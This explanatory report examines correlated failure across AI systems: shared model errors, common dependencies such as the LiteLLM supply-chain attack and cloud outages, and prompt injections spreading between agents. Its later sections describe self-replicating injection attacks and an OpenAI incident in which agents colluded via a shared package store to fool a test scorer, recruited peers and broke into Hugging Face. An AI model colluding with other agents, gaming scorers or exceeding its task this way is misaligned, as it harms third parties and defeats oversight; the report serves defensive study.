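Voting may help this much, even though the programs often fail together, because only some of them share a mistake. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs share one, probably the one about circles, and that it makes them all fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs if at least two of its members have the mistake, which is true of 31% of groups. The average group would therefore fail about 131 times (31% of 419) and the worst group 419 times, and both figures match the reported results.

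On this account, voting removed nearly all the failures that belonged to one program alone. Most of these came from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times and raised the average. But voting removed only about a sixth of the failures from the shared mistake, reducing the average from 157 to 131. Had more than half of the programs made that mistake, voting would have increased those failures, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. So N-version programming protects well against one unusually poor program but offers little protection against an error that many programs share. Someone who knew in advance that Codex did best on this task could also have used one of its programs alone and had no failures.

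This was a single task, and Bishop's doubts about it also apply to AI programmers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages. Programs from different models again failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. A vote among three achieved 43% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the request.

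### Shared wrong answers in language models

Separate language models also tend to make the same mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second set, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

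Comparing the models' agreement with chance can overstate how much they have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A good question writer includes one that misleads people, and two models could both choose it without sharing anything special. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by testing whether each pair of models agrees on a wrong answer more often than other models in the group do on the same question. For a customer who wants a second opinion, shared errors are a problem whatever their cause.

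Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Good models agree a lot simply because they are often right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

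Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models would agree on 80% of questions by chance and actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Independent models score 0. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

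Part of this trend could come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Models' mistakes can also become more similar while joint failures become rarer. Suppose two old models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently, so that both are wrong on 4%. Two new models each get 4% wrong, but half of each one's errors are shared, so both are wrong on 2%, half the old rate. The second model adds less protection than before, though, because it now catches half of the first one's errors instead of four-fifths.

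Shared failures matter most when one AI system checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a model from the Llama family right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

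Correlated errors also matter wherever many organisations make the same kind of decision, such as trading shares or hiring staff. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable and correctly ranked low. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has much less chance of being judged fairly by another firm than if the models' errors were independent.

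### When every model is wrong

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, every model was wrong. No system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or in any other way, can get those problems right.

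Chen also tried to predict this figure from the correlations between pairs of models, and got only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and all three are independent as a group, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But if the first two are independent and the third is wrong exactly when they are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, yet all three are wrong on one question in four. A company that tests its models only two at a time could miss this higher rate of shared failure.

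The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A few mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking would also change the figure a good deal. Outside mathematics, all the models failed together on 7.9% of programming tasks, and on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Chen found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single model.

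Results for particular pairs of models differ widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens.

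*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives the best counterexample. Across 62 tasks, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while those of a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Yet Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study. The tasks differed, and the model versions may have too. It seems we can only say whether two models are independent at a particular task, not in general.

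### What the models have in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists factors that can cause separate models to make the same errors, including shared training data, a common ancestor model, shared training methods and shared software around the model. A customer who switches vendors changes only some of these.

Shared training data is probably the hardest to avoid, because developers draw on much of the same public text and code. If a mistake is common on the web, many models will learn it. Such a mistake can make an input difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense even if it looks easy to a person. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

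Shared methods also seem to matter, but less than one might expect. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two sets of test results, models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic design. Two models of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Their early results also suggest that models with quite different internal designs may still make similar errors.

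A model can also pick up another model's mistakes through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public link between the two. Distillation is one possible explanation. Another is that both models were built from the same earlier model.

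None of these studies shows how much each cause contributes. Finding out would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem. The studies also test models on ordinary questions rather than hostile inputs. According to Ghanem, hostile inputs made for one model often affect others, especially those with a similar structure.

Ghanem advises measuring independence instead of inferring it from the vendors' names. If one model writes software and another checks it, the tester can divide the rate at which the checker misses the first model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of one means the two models are independent, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. The tester has to repeat the test whenever either model changes, which adds to the cost of buying a second model.

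## Which software and services do AI agents have in common?

Most AI agents rely on a handful of model developers, a handful of cloud companies, and free software libraries that the agents' owners may not know they are using. A firm that buys a second model to check the first changes only one of these three dependencies.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI agent to move a flight to Friday. The request needs roughly these parts:

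1. The application, usually the company's own code, receives the message and adds the customer's booking and some instructions.
2. An *agent framework*, ready-made code for running agents, sends all this to a model, carries out the action the model chooses and sends back the result. It repeats this until the task is finished.
3. A *gateway library* translates each request into the format that a particular developer's API expects. It also handles the access keys, secret codes that show which customer is paying.
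4. The network carries the request. The Domain Name System supplies the address, and a company such as Cloudflare often sits in front of the service to filter out attacks.
5. The model provider runs the model and returns an answer, such as an instruction to look up Friday's flights.
6. A cloud company supplies the computers for the model, and often for the travel company's application too.
7. A *tool protocol*, a common format for connecting agents to other programs, carries the instruction to the booking system. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024.

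The agent may repeat this loop many times for one request, and it stops if any part fails. If each of the seven parts worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the agent would work 0.999⁷ ≈ 99.3% of the time and be down for about 61 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for each part.

A rival travel company would write its own application but could easily share everything else on the list. Each company knows which model provider and cloud company it uses, because it pays them. Libraries are harder to notice, because a framework can install a gateway library that nobody at the company chose. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names five AI tools, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands, that can install LiteLLM, a popular gateway library, in this way. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* searched the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of ready-made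 Python code, and found 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency. The number that rely on LiteLLM is larger, because this count leaves out packages that depend on one of those 2,337.

### A few companies at the bottom

Three foundation-model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The largest of the three must therefore have more than a quarter of all deployments, and a fault at that provider could reach all of its deployments. Trout and colleagues took the 80% figure from earlier work, so its accuracy depends on how that work counted deployments. A single deployment could be anything from a small trial to a bank's whole customer service.

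The investment firm Menlo Ventures similarly estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of business use of language models through APIs. Menlo surveyed about 500 people who make decisions about AI at American companies and combined their answers with its own model of the market. It owns part of Anthropic, which had the largest share.

Cloud computing is somewhat less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, which works from companies' published revenues and its own estimates. That figure covers all kinds of computing, not only AI. The risks from cloud and model concentration overlap, because Google is on both lists and the other model developers rent computers from the big cloud companies.

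One failure at a model provider could bring claims from a large fraction of an insurer's customers on the same day. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI, regard losses from such failures as uninsurable and advise insurers to exclude them for now. If insurers follow this advice, their customers will carry the risk themselves.

### Models that are slow to replace

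Figures for API use leave out models that companies run themselves. Companies can do this with an *open-weight* model, which its developer publishes in trained form for anyone to download. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American ones.

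The chairmen's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and its AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so a regulator would not have found the dependence in their contracts.

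The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to find than radios on a tower, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, may be an example. MeriTalk reports that the model it uses is based on another developer's open-weight model. A software firm whose programmers use Cursor could then depend on a developer it has never heard of.

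The comparison with Huawei fits the problem of finding the models better than the problem of replacing them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removal could take years and cost billions, but that estimate is based on physical equipment. For AI models, the chairmen describe months of work, which is still a long time if someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that is already answering customers.

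Downloaded models also carry different risks from rented ones. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep running if Alibaba went bankrupt or lost its internet connection, so it can't go down the way an API can. The chairmen note that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would mostly affect future versions, because nobody can easily take back a model that a company already has. For the same reason, nobody can repair all the copies at once. They share flaws, as old PHP installations do, and each owner has to find and replace its own. The same would be true of the American open-weight models that the chairmen want companies to use instead.

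### LiteLLM: one library, many keys

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through a single format, according to TechRadar. Companies like it because it makes changing models easy. FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, uses it to pick models from many providers by quality, speed and cost. LiteLLM's users therefore depend less on any one model developer, but they all depend on LiteLLM. It also often has access to a company's keys for several developers.

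On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI that searched the computers they were installed on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The stolen data included database passwords and keys to cloud accounts and other computers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), as well as keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Hacker News (2026). LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every password and key on the affected computer, since the stolen copies would still work after the software was deleted.

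LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the trouble started with Trivy, a security scanner that they ran on their code before each release. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. As with CrowdStrike, a defensive product damaged the systems it was supposed to protect. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, also blamed their own release process. All its steps shared one environment, so a compromised scanner could read the permanent passwords for publishing new versions. Users of LiteLLM's own hosted service and its official ready-to-run package were unaffected, because both were locked to specific versions of the software.

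The attack was discovered by accident. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how LiteLLM reached the computer of one of the company's engineers. The engineer was using Cursor, which ran a Model Context Protocol plug-in that depended on LiteLLM. LiteLLM in turn depended on Trivy, so the engineer's computer was exposed to a failure four steps away.

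Cursor fetched the altered version six minutes after it appeared. A mistake in the malware made it copy itself endlessly, and the computer froze with about 11,000 processes running. After restarting it, the engineer used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to look for the cause. According to FutureSearch, the early suspicion was that Claude Code itself had got stuck in a loop. Within half an hour of the restart, the engineer had found the malware in LiteLLM. If the attackers had written it more carefully, it could have kept collecting keys for much longer.

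### How many systems did it reach?

Published counts for the LiteLLM attack measure different things, and news reports have often mixed them up.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the store and its staff removed the files. FutureSearch also downloaded an altered version at 11:58 UTC, 79 minutes after the first one appeared. The often-quoted figure of 47,000 downloads comes from FutureSearch and covers only the first 46 minutes.

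PyPI used the downloads to estimate how many users take updates without checking them. Programmers and their machines normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. That makes about 260,000 installations in the two and a half hours, and the 119,000 downloads were 46% of those. So nearly half of installations fetched whatever version was newest, while the rest had asked for a particular older version or had some other limit in place. Package authors were even less careful, as 88% of the 2,337 packages FutureSearch found would have accepted the altered versions.

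None of these numbers is a count of victims. A company's test machines may download the same library hundreds of times a day, and one of the two altered versions caused damage only on computers that used a certain part of LiteLLM.

In August 2026, the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock made a larger claim, linking some 434,000 files that the attackers had collected to about 2,500 organisations, including some of the world's largest companies. The collection began on 19 March, minutes after the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) were already in the collection before the altered versions of LiteLLM came out. The dates in the files are therefore inconsistent with GitGuardian (2026), which attributed the whole collection to the 40 minutes that those versions were on PyPI.

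That leaves 103 organisations that first appear in the records on the day of the LiteLLM attack. This isn't a reliable count of LiteLLM's victims either, because some of the other 2,085 may have lost more keys through LiteLLM. Many of the files also come from automated build systems, so the records may miss people who installed it on their own laptops. But the figure of 2,500 clearly describes the whole campaign, not just the LiteLLM attack. It counts organisations whose data seems to be in the files, and as The Hacker News points out, an organisation's presence there does not establish that anyone used its stolen keys.

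A few cases of harm are certain. Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta paused its work with Mercor afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). So an attack on a library that helps companies use AI models caused trouble for the developers of those models, through a supplier they shared. In the earlier Trivy stage, the attackers also took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

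The damage may continue for a long time. Some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later, TechRadar reports, and the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably go on using them. Hudson Rock ran a programme to warn the owners, but many of the files contain working passwords and nothing to show whose they are, so nobody can warn those owners. GitGuardian calls this the most useful finding of the analysis.

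LiteLLM's maintainers responded in March with separate environments for each step, short-lived passwords and fixed versions of the tools they use. In October 2026, an attacker published another altered version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was checking which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon accounts.

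The October attack had a different cause. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. Staff removed the file containing it within hours but never cancelled the key, which kept working for more than four months. The attack also reached some of the official ready-to-run packages, which had been safe in March. Customers who had switched to those packages because of the first attack could still have become victims if they took the latest release that day.

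### Outages without an attacker

Shared services can fail without being attacked, as two large outages showed in late 2025. On 20 October, two automatic processes in Amazon's cloud interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the Domain Name System. Programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down along with Snapchat, Signal and many others.

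Amazon's engineers corrected the entry in about three hours, but the disruption lasted most of the day. The system that manages Amazon's rented computers relies on DynamoDB, and it lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system had so many machines to reconnect that it fell further and further behind. The outage was therefore a cascade within Amazon as well as a common-cause failure for Perplexity and Snapchat.

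Cloudflare failed on 18 November. A change to the permissions in one of its databases doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software reads. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software crashed on Cloudflare's machines around the world. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or X. A second supplier works as a backup only if it does not depend on the same service that failed. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have found both unavailable because both relied on Cloudflare, even though rival companies make them and nothing was wrong with either model.

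Pendleton and colleagues warned in January 2024 about relying on a handful of huge cloud companies, and they think several large outages have since proved them right. They also expect that as AI takes over more human work, fewer people will be able to step in when a system fails.

For customers, these outages were easier to detect and recover from than the LiteLLM attack. Everyone noticed Cloudflare's failure within minutes, and customers' services came back when Cloudflare repaired its own. The LiteLLM malware was designed to go unnoticed, and removing it from PyPI did not help people whose keys the attackers already had. Each victim had to discover the theft and replace its own keys. Having accounts at three model developers makes a company safer against an outage, but if it keeps all three keys in one gateway, a thief who breaks into the gateway gets all three.

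### When failures only happen together

During Cloudflare's November outage, the company's status page, where it reports problems to customers, also went down by coincidence. Another company hosted that page on separate machines, so its failure was one reason Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack on both.

In about a week in November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the longest nationwide halt to departing flights since the attacks of 11 September 2001, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), experts saw no sign of hacking and thought the outages were mostly unrelated, though people online blamed AI agents.

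The organisations gave different explanations at the time. Chase blamed a bug in its own software. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft said that a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced capacity had together overwhelmed its servers while they were recovering, which was a cascade within a single company.

Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly six million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Yet there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Reports were high because the outages affected many people, or people who were quick to complain, rather than because there were many outages.

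Independent outages also cluster by chance more often than most people expect, so several in one week are weak evidence of a common cause. If major outages are independent and average five every 30 days, or about 1.2 a week, three or more will occur in about 11% of weeks, or roughly six weeks a year.

There may still have been a looser connection. Companies are hurrying to update old software because AI models have become so good at finding flaws in it, and Walker reports that most of the November outages were attributed to such updates. AI tools also help engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. Hurried repairs do cause failures. Cloudflare, for example, had another outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, after a change meant to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw. Such a rush would make outages more frequent at many companies, but not simultaneous,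 and using a second cloud provider would not help. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb, however, thought that AI-written code had nothing to do with the November outages.

A better test than timing is to look for a component that the failed systems used and the others did not. In the CrowdStrike failure, that component was easy to identify because only Windows computers with the company's software crashed. Nobody has named a component that Chase, United, the FAA and Microsoft shared and that failed that week.

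## Can an attack spread from one AI agent to the next?

One agent can pass an attacker's instructions to another, so two agents can fail together even if they share no faulty component. Researchers have made attacks spread this way through most of a simulated population of agents. So far, no such outbreak has been well documented among agents in ordinary use. In July 2026, however, agents at OpenAI drew hundreds of other agents into a real attack without an outside attacker.

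### Why agents pass on what they read

Companies connect their AI agents because departments depend on each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a human resources agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. Suppose an attacker hides a prompt injection in a job application. The human resources agent may follow it, because language models can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from the text they are processing. If the agent then repeats the injection in a message to the payroll agent, the payroll agent may follow it too.

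The payroll agent may even be the easier one to fool. Agents in the same system usually trust each other's messages and don't filter them, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), so an injection can avoid checks that apply only to material from outside.

Agents can also pass on an injection without exchanging messages. One agent may save the injected text in memory it shares with other agents, or include it in a report that someone forwards to a colleague, whose own agent reads it weeks later.

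Only text spreads in these cases. The agents' models stay the same and nobody has to install anything, whereas the LiteLLM attack spread malicious code. In the worms that Zhou and Freeman (2026) forecast in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a small AI model would copy itself from one cheap device to the next.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the *reproduction number*, R. For agents, R is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. It depends on how many agents the attack reaches and how often it works:

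R = agents that read a compromised agent's output × chance that reading it compromises them

R is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If eight agents read a compromised agent's output and the attack works on half of them, R is 4. One compromised agent leads to four more, those four lead to 16, and the tenth round adds about a million. If R is 0.8, an attack that starts with one agent compromises an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first, before it dies out.

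Suppose R would be 4 in a uniform population where every agent is susceptible. If only a fraction s of the agents are susceptible, R falls to 4 × s. R is then below 1 when fewer than a quarter of agents are susceptible, so a defender can stop the growth without protecting every agent. R also falls during an outbreak because fewer clean agents remain.

This threshold assumes that every agent is equally likely to read the output of any other. Real agents mostly interact with agents in their own company, which often run on the same model. If a fifth of all agents are susceptible, the formula gives an R of 0.8, which looks safe. But if those susceptible agents are all the agents at a fifth of the companies, R inside those companies is still close to 4, and an attack that gets into one of them will spread through it. Changing suppliers may not help much, because most deployments rely on the same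 three model providers, and separately built models can share errors.

Some agents also have far more contacts than others. Suppose that 90 out of 100 agents each exchange messages with two others, the remaining ten each do so with 20, and a compromised agent passes the attack to each contact 10% of the time. The attack reaches the ten busy agents more often because it travels through contacts. If the contacts are otherwise random, an agent that the attack reaches has about 10.5 contacts on average besides the one it came from, so R is about 1.05 and the attack can grow. Calculating R from the average of 3.8 contacts per agent would give only 0.38. Securing just the ten busy agents would bring R down to 0.1 or less.

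People who recover from measles are immune, but an agent can catch the same attack again from the same file after its owner wipes its memory. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) exploited configuration files that remain after a conversation ends, so starting a new conversation may not remove it. But a developer can update a rented model for all its users at once, which is much faster than a vaccination campaign.

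### The demonstrations of 2024

In 2024, three research groups showed that an attack could spread from one AI agent to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when writing new ones. Their attack was a *self-replicating prompt*, which is text that makes a model repeat it in its output. They tested it with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron.

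*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results from an updated version of this work. In one setup, about one in five emails from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant, so an assistant that wrote to ten clean ones would compromise about two on average. The attack also made assistants add confidential details to their emails. In a test that passed the attack along 20 times, both the copying and the leak still worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests took place in a controlled setting, not on public email systems.

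In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could read images. They put one altered image into one agent's memory, then had the agents talk in random pairs. The image spread from agent to agent and made them ignore their safety rules, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) recount in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. If the number of affected agents doubled every round, it would grow from one to a million in 20 rounds. Because the pairs were random, the simulation fits the simple theory better than most workplaces would. Gu and colleagues worked out what a defence would have to achieve to stop the spread, but left open how to build one.

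In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari also spread an attack between agents, using text that the agents passed on in their ordinary messages. They found that labelling each message as coming from another agent helped contain the spread when combined with other safeguards.

### Attacks that travel in shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a setup closer to office life. Each simulated person had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't contact each other and acted only when their owners asked them to read, write or edit something. The researchers planted an attack in a single document and tracked it as people shared their work. They ran the test in 36 simulated settings, including software teams and social gatherings, each with three to 12 assistants.

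All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the choice of model made a large difference. The attacker's goal reached the memory of 98% of assistants with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Once it had infected one assistant, the attack had an estimated 98% chance of surviving each further step with DeepSeek and 71% with Luna. At those rates, about 82% of DeepSeek chains would survive ten further steps, compared with about 3% of Luna chains.

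The researchers also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna and at least 90% with DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-120B. Each assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This average, R, later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. If assistants contacted each other at random, making just over half of them resistant would stop the attack from growing even at an R of 2.1.

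Contact was far from random, though. The number of infected assistants rose by about one every two time steps instead of multiplying, because clean assistants seldom opened an infected document. Those that opened one adopted the attacker's goal at least 69% of the time, whichever model they used. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers.

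The attack also persisted in documents. One document kept infecting assistants for 41 time steps and led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't help for long while such a document is still circulating.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful company. In the main runs, infected assistants contacted an online service run by the attacker, which kept the planted text from degrading as assistants summarised and reworded it. A company that lets its assistants reach only approved sites would block that version of the attack. The assistants' software also saved text to memory without screening it. A standard filter caught every infected memory the researchers tested, but it also flagged four of 24 harmless ones.

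The attack was more expensive to develop against better models. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version that spread with Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They warn that this doesn't show that Grok is immune, because Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

### How close is this to ordinary use?

OpenAI has seen self-replicating injections in its own training. It uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to look for weaknesses in its models before wider release, and its earlier models were highly vulnerable to it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). In September 2026, the company disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations, but the finding suggests that an attacker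 with a capable model might not need specialist knowledge to produce such an injection.

Attackers or pranksters are already publicly posting prompt injections aimed at AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 such posts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These were attempts, and the count doesn't show that any agent passed an injection on.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Together, four defences built into the system cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

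According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions could also make agents worse at working together.

### The message board at OpenAI

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running a test of hacking skills on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR with a member of Redwood Research, reports that agents looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of each other in an internal store of software packages that they all used. One of them started leaving messages there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

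The agents wanted to fool the program that scored the test. They divided up the work, and one agent at times sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

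When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their recorded reasoning, agents noted that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers.

That 90% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Agents were often on the board because they had already been looking for a way to cheat, and the board's users were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched. METR has data only on agents that used the board, so it can't tell how many others would have refused.

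METR found agents coordinating with each other, with no outside attacker planting text to take control of them. A filter that looks for an outsider's commands would have found nothing. The messages didn't have to override their readers' goals, because most readers were already trying to get a passing score on an impossible task. The reproduction number doesn't fit well, since a single message on the board could reach hundreds of agents at once without passing from one to the next. Coordination and infection aren't completely separate, though. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks, which is closer to one agent changing another's behaviour.

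OpenAI ran the agents in separate environments, but they all needed the same package store to install software. Its makers hadn't designed it to keep users' activity apart, and it became a communication channel between the agents. Companies that check only the official message links between their agents would miss a channel like this.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could examine only the period OpenAI chose. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Greenblatt also writes that most of the activity came from an internal model and roughly 5% from the released GPT-5.6 Sol.

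OpenAI's agents had also used a public wiki as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the site's history that found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. In some posts, agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment similar to the Hugging Face breach, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Separating the agents inside OpenAI's network would not have closed this channel, because the wiki was on the open internet.

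### Continuing another agent's plan

An AI agent that rarely starts harmful work may still continue it after another agent has begun. Wu and colleagues at Tencent built 20 tasks to test this. Four AI systems took harmful actions 0–5% of the time when they started the tasks normally, but continued half-finished harmful work 40–95% of the time when they took it over. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when the researchers simply asked for the same harmful action.

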